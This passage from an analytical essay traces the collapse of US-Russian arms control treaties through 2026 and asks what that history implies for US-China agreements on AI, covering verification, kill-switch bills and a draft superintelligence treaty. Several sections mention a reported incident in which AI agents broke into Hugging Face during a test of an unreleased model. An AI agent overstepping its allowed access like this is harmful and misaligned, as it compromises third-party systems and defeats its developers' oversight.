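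START lasted its full 15 years, until December 2009. New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, so the real number was about 1,700, according to von Hippel. It expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides observe its main limits for another year, but the US government never replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

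| Treaty | In force from | Last inspections in Russia | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | 2001, when the inspection period ran out | The United States withdraws in 2019 |
| CFE Treaty | 1992 | 2007 | Russia withdraws in 2023 |
| START | 1994 | 2009 | Expires in 2009 |
| New START | 2011 | 2020 | Expires in 2026 |

### Inspections after relations soured

In 2011 the United States and Russia each carried out 18 inspections under New START, the yearly maximum, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Inspections continued for about six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, although they would be expected to depend on trust more than any other part of a treaty, because a government has to let a rival's officers into its bases. The Covid-19 pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia has not announced an inspection team since 25 February 2020, according to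 the U.S. State Department (2023).

Politics then kept New START inspections from resuming. The State Department says that from June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, it was ready to receive Russian inspectors. NTI's *New START Treaty* reports that in August Russia refused an American inspection and suspended all inspections, blaming American travel restrictions. In November Russia called off a meeting of the commission where the two sides settled treaty disputes. According to the Arms Control Association, Moscow first said the meeting was postponed but later refused to set a new date because of American policy on the war. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia then stopped sending notifications and data on its forces, and by June the United States was withholding data from its missile tests.

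The limits lasted longer than the inspections. A January 2026 State Department report estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded them, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. If so, Russia kept roughly to the limits for almost four years after the invasion and three years after suspending the treaty.

This is some evidence of a lasting mutual interest in limits. Each side could watch the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and neither gained much from adding warheads if the other would do the same. But Russia was also fighting an expensive war, so it may have had other uses for the money. The estimate is less certain than one based on inspections, because satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. That uncertainty matters more now that the treaty has expired. Von Hippel notes that the United States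 has enough warheads in reserve and room on its missiles to double its deployed force relatively quickly.

### Diplomacy since New START expired

American and Russian officials discussed the expiry in Abu Dhabi in early February 2026, during talks on Ukraine. The Kremlin said both sides saw the need for negotiations as soon as possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). They did agree to restore a high-level link between their armed forces that had lapsed in 2021.

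Negotiations had still not begun that autumn. The American under-secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, wanted a new treaty to include China and tactical weapons, according to the Bulgarian publication Banker's *САЩ определиха условие за нов договор за ядрения арсенал* (2026). On 1 October Putin said Russia was ready to return to talks on strategic weapons. But later that month his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue and he did not yet see the conditions for one, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

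On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries, and issued a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration set no date for the dialogue and did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Eight days before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a commitment to restrict artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) does not list such a commitment among the declaration's main points.

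The day after the summit, Ryabkov said it could be a starting point but nobody had grounds to say formal talks would begin soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests beginning with an agreement among the three countries to warn one another of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, so the missing one is between the United States and China. A more ambitious proposal is for all three to voluntarily observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to exceed that number anyway, but the arrangement could be unstable without inspections.

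### Other reasons for the treaties to fail

Gorbachev lost power in December 1991, before the CFE Treaty and START had come into force, and his successors kept both for more than a decade. Putin stayed in all three treaties during his first seven years as president. These dates make it difficult to argue that Gorbachev's new thinking produced the treaties and that they ended because Russia abandoned it.

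The United States also played a large part in ending the treaties. It left the INF Treaty and ignored a Russian offer to keep New START's limits. Political change in Moscow cannot by itself explain those decisions, although Russia's conduct in Ukraine gave Washington good reason to distrust any offer.

The American exit from the ABM Treaty in 2002 made it harder to replace a US-Russian nuclear treaty more than 20 years later. Russia did not carry out the old Soviet threat to leave START, but it abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that had not yet come into force. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as his answer to American missile defences. By early 2026, members of Congress and the Trump administration were arguing that any new agreement had to cover those weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026).

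NATO's enlargement harmed the CFE Treaty most, because the treaty's ceilings made little sense once former Warsaw Pact states had joined NATO. It explains the end of the nuclear treaties less well, since Russia signed New START after NATO had expanded three times. China's missiles mattered little to the CFE Treaty, which covered conventional forces in Europe, but a great deal to the INF Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times, China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. Washington now uses that growth as its main argument against another treaty with Russia alone.

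Of these causes, Russia's economic recovery creates the most difficulty for the reversal test. The economy grew quickly from 1999 to 2008, so by the time Moscow suspended the CFE Treaty it could afford a better army. Russian politics turned away from the West in the same years. If Soviet poverty alone had produced the treaties, they should also have weakened at about this time. The end of the CFE Treaty therefore cannot show whether new thinking or economic decline explains the treaties, which is the question historians most want to settle.

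The treaties faced so many pressures that they might well have ended regardless of what had caused them. Suppose that treaties based on trust between leaders had a 90 per cent chance of ending by 2026, and that treaties based on lasting mutual interest had a 70 per cent chance, because China and the end of the Warsaw Pact would have strained them too. A historian who began with even odds between the two explanations should then put the probability of the trust explanation at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the treaties' ending is similarly weak evidence for the trust explanation whenever both kinds of treaty were likely to fail.

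Trust could also have been essential to making the INF Treaty in 1987 and much less important to keeping it ten years later. Gorbachev had to overrule his generals to give up the SS-20s, but once the missiles were scrapped, his successors would have had to pay for new ones to reverse his decision. If a treaty collapsed decades after it was signed, that would not show that trust had been unnecessary to reach it, or that the loss of trust had caused the collapse.

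### What the later record supports

The reductions have lasted better than the treaties. According to von Hippel, the combined American and Soviet arsenals peaked at about 60,000 warheads in 1986, and by 2018 the United States and Russia were down to about 8,000. Most of that reduction came after Gorbachev left office, and both countries met New START's limits in 2018, four years after the annexation of Crimea. Since then the reductions have stopped, but neither country has rebuilt anything close to its Cold War arsenal.

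Some agreements from the 1980s are also still working. The two governments agreed in 1987 to set up centres for exchanging urgent messages about nuclear risks, and in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. On 11 September 2001 Washington used the centres to assure Moscow that American forces were not preparing to attack Russia. The same leaders made these agreements and the INF Treaty, in the same months and with the same degree of trust. The agreements must therefore have outlasted the treaty more because of what they require than because of who made them. A launch notification takes almost no money or effort and removes no weapons, so a hostile government has little reason to stop sending it.

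Crisis fear explains this later period poorly. The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably brought Russia and the United States closer to nuclear war than they had been for decades. Washington responded by breaking off its talks with Moscow on strategic stability, and Russia by refusing inspections, much as the Soviet Union had walked out of the missile talks in 1983. Putin offered to keep New START's limits about three and a half years after the invasion, which a defender of the slow version of the argument could cite, but his offer would not have removed any weapons. A shared belief in the danger was not enough either. In January 2022, a month before the invasion, the five main nuclear powers endorsed Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three presidents later repeated it in Shenzhen, when no limits were in force.

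The later treaties are also evidence of what other leaders might have signed in Gorbachev's place. Putin signed a strategic treaty with equal limits in 2002, and Medvedev later signed another, which supports the view that such treaties did not need Gorbachev. Unequal terms have been much rarer. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, accepted them in START II, which would have eliminated all of Russia's heavy missiles, but the Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000. Yeltsin was friendlier to the West than his successors and also governed a much poorer country, so his example is consistent with both new thinking and economic strain as explanations.

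China is now asking the United States for an asymmetric reduction. Trump said before the Shenzhen summit that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. He called this "a hard thing". The United States in 2026 has nothing like the Soviet Union's economic troubles in the 1980s, so we cannot tell from his reluctance whether Gorbachev gave up more than his rival because he believed in doing so or because he could not afford to continue the arms race.

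## What the history implies for AI agreements

Writers who want the United States and China to limit artificial intelligence (AI) often use nuclear arms control as a model. The comparison became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If crisis fear produced the INF Treaty, a frightening enough incident might lead the two countries to a binding agreement. But such an agreement may also require political change if the treaty depended on Gorbachev.

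### What shocks have produced

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Some of them study the years just after the invention of the atomic bomb, when governments seriously discussed giving the technology up. In the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international organisation control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, according to one of the works, as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz concludes that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, but that most of them fail.

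*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. Governments responded to this shock by greatly strengthening the inspection system. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for about two decades by then, so the shock improved an existing agreement.

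Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, comes closest to applying crisis fear to AI. He argues that states accepted expensive and intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and he cites Kennedy's reported view that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in war. But the inspections he has in mind mainly affected countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did not open their missile bases to each other until the INF Treaty, 25 years after the Cuban crisis.

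After the 1991 coup, the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew tactical nuclear weapons without a treaty. This was the fastest response to a shock in the history of the three treaties, and both governments had already considered the step sensible. An AI disaster could plausibly lead to similar steps, but it is less likely by itself to make two rivals accept a binding limit on something they both want.

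### Three meanings of political change

People who say that politics must change before rivals can disarm may mean a new regime, a leader with new priorities, or different officials making the decisions.

| Kind of change | Moscow by December 1987 | A possible equivalent for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New regime | None; the Communist Party still ruled alone | China becomes a democracy |
| Leader with new priorities | Gorbachev had been in office since March 1985 | A leader in Washington or Beijing who cares more about limiting AI than about being ahead |
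| Different officials decide | Gorbachev and two civilian colleagues gave up the SS-23 without the General Staff | Safety specialists gain influence over trade, military or industry officials |

The INF Treaty most supports the view that a leader's priorities had to change. Andropov and Chernenko led the same regime and refused the zero option. New officials also mattered, especially in the decision on the SS-23, but Gorbachev had appointed them and chose when to exclude the generals. The case gives little reason to think that they could have produced the treaty under a leader who did not want it. It also counts against waiting for China to become a democracy before seeking an AI agreement, since the Soviet Union signed before its first competitive elections.

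One new leader was enough because Reagan had wanted the zero option since 1981. Gorbachev also led the side that had to give up more. With AI, that side might be the United States, because the leading country would give up more under a common limit on new models, and Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead. The leader who has to overrule their own experts could therefore be an American president, although China's leader would also have to admit foreign inspectors to secret sites.

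### The test of 2026

The Hugging Face breach had some quick effects in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, say they paused some of their training in August. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September, but it was voluntary. Relations with China developed more slowly.

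| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | The United States and China agree at a Beijing summit to new talks on AI safety |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| September | The two governments hold a first AI dialogue and agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 16 November | Washington further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi Jinping discuss AI in Shenzhen |

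The breach cannot have started the talks, because the United States and China had agreed to them two months earlier, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Gorbachev's abolition plan similarly came before Chernobyl. The incident channel is easier to connect with the breach, but its timing is the only evidence for a link.

The U.S. and Chinese governments both described their AI dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House promised another exchange by November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had been reluctant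 in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying, more generally, that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, the agreement would restrict how armies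 use AI but leave companies free to build more powerful models.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at Shenzhen, and by 4 December there was no sign of a binding agreement. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Binding rules were still only proposals inside the United States too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House had told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Three bills in Congress would have created a regulator that could block dangerous models. Another, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it was still in committee in late November.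 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests that the act might not cover the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a structured test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

These results fit the view that a shock without a change in leaders' priorities produces precautions that require little of either side. The incident channel resembles the nuclear risk centres of 1987, which required little and removed no weapons. But fewer than five months had passed since the disclosure, whereas Moscow took 39 months after leaving the missile talks to offer a separate INF agreement. The agents also belonged to an American company, so Beijing could regard the breach as mainly an American failure. A disaster that harmed both countries would be a better test.

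The officials who run the talks may also affect their outcome. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first dialogue took place within the economic and trade consultations. Bessent has spoken for the American side. The same negotiators are dealing with tariffs, while the two governments argue over chips. If Beijing made limits on AI depend on access to American chips, the result would resemble the package that held up the INF Treaty until February 1987. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use, so for now the two subjects are at least formally separate.

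Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The result could bring in officials who favour stricter rules at home, but it helps the prospects of a treaty less, because members of both parties also want tighter controls on chip sales to China. A treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, and the Democrats will have 56. It would also need a president willing to negotiate it, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

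### The case against trusting Beijing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI treaties with China altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the National Institute for Public Policy published in July. They argue that China wants such treaties because it is behind and intends to cheat. American law would force American companies to obey, they say, while the Communist Party would make sure that its members ignored the rules. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the tools for making them and access to them over the internet.

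The INF Treaty is a difficult case for this argument. The Soviet Union had no independent courts to enforce the treaty, yet it destroyed its missiles and let American inspectors watch. It complied because Gorbachev wanted the agreement and the Americans could check. Dodge and Hochberg could instead cite the Krasnoyarsk radar, the army units that Moscow relabelled to avoid the CFE limits, and the banned missile that Washington accused Vladimir Putin's Russia of testing. Washington made that accusation long after the INF inspections had ended. The record suggests that a state without the rule of law can keep an agreement while its leader wants it and others can inspect, but a later leader may not want it.

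Dodge and Hochberg have a stronger argument when they say that AI is hard to inspect, since the same model can write a legal brief and plan a cyberattack. But that problem would exist even between two democracies. Their policy also depends on controlling chips that are already in use, so it would need much of the same information about where the chips are that an agreement would need. And if China is behind, it would benefit from a limit that held back the United States, and would risk losing that benefit if it were caught cheating.

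They also claim that treaties restricted what the United States could learn about its rivals' weapons. But former American officials whom Chow cites think the current talks can show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. This is a good reason to talk even to a government that might cheat, but not a sufficient reason to sign a treaty with it. The INF case suggests looking, before signing, for signs that Xi wants limits enough to accept inspection. His public statements in 2026 do not show this.

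### Lost growth and private companies

Gorbachev could tell his colleagues that the arms race was exhausting the Soviet economy, but a leader who wanted to limit AI would have to give up expected growth. Finke assumes that governments negotiating an agreement would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for years. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, though people could keep using existing systems.

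Limits on AI do not offer the kind of savings that Moscow could expect from cutting troops, unless governments come to believe that AI will cause mass unemployment or some other expensive harm. This difference weakens the Soviet troop cuts as a precedent more than it weakens the INF Treaty, which saved Moscow almost nothing. Even so, Gorbachev could treat the missiles as a small part of a policy that promised large savings later.

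AI also differs from Soviet missiles in who owns it. The Soviet state owned the SS-20s and the factories that made them, so once the Politburo agreed, officials could order the missiles destroyed. Private companies own the leading American models, so a president would need their consent or a law, and either route would give more people a chance to object. Soviet arms makers also had influence, but Gorbachev did not depend on their votes or on private investors.

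Changing who makes the decisions may matter more for AI than it did for arms control in 1987, because company executives are now among the people deciding. Companies can also pause their own work without a treaty, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did. But such a pause is a weak signal to Beijing because it reflects a company's fears. Gorbachev's troop cuts were a stronger signal because they showed what a government was prepared to give up. Beijing would likewise learn more from a pause required by US law.

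### Verification and the cost of delay

Baker is fairly optimistic that inspectors could check compliance with an AI agreement, provided that governments prepare. He considers rules on training, in which developers create a model by running enormous calculations on thousands of specialised chips. Devices built into the chips could record how owners used the chips, and inspectors could check the devices for tampering. Much of this technology still needs development, and states would worry about exposing secrets. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear bases, which were at least as sensitive as data centres.

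He also finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected strategic weapons under START. He therefore recommends building a limited system for AI first and expanding it when politicians are ready. His study deliberately leaves aside other reasons why negotiations might fail. Those reasons mattered a great deal in the Soviet case, since Moscow accepted foreign inspectors only under Gorbachev.

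The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go much further. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until scientists know how to control it. The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
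| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Keeping more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China, in which each could verify the other's compliance independently. They say the political will for it does not exist, but they want a text ready in case that changes.

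Waiting for a willing leader did harm in the 1980s, but the missiles did not become harder to count. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that AI will become harder to control. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. Developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months at the slowest rate, or about four months at the fastest. Over the 39 months that Moscow took to return with an INF offer, even the slowest rate would reduce the computation needed about 35-fold. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research, although those restrictions would be harder to verify than limits on chip use.

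Barnett rates three of five political obstacles as reversible, including the influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept verification. He thinks it would be almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training such a model might take 10,000 chips or more, but a few chips could run it, and anyone with the files could copy them. A government could not convincingly prove that it had deleted every copy. The INF Treaty worked by destroying weapons that both sides had already built, and that method would be of little use once a dangerous model existed. An AI treaty would have to stop governments and companies from creating such a model in the first place.

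Time also affects an agreement after both sides sign it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Most of the follower's progress initially comes from learning what the leader has done, so when the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But if both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a secret project can catch up faster, and after two years it needs less than six months. That leaves the other side little time to discover the project and respond.

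In Gan's main example, both countries gain enough from the agreement to cover the cost of the necessary monitoring until about month 19. If they also carry out verified safety research, the agreement lasts until about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot work from the start. Gan's inputs are assumptions, so the dates are only illustrative. But an agreement could plausibly weaken over time in this way, which is the opposite of what happened with the SS-20s, where breaking the treaty became harder once the missiles were gone. A pause that also limited new chips would avoid much of this problem.

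Preparation matters more for AI than it did for missiles. Marshal Akhromeyev's group had a plan for nuclear abolition nearly ready months before Gorbachev adopted it, and an AI treaty could also be drafted before a leader wants one. Verification is harder to leave until then. If the monitoring devices have to be part of the chips, manufacturers must add them before they sell the chips, perhaps years before any leader wants an agreement.
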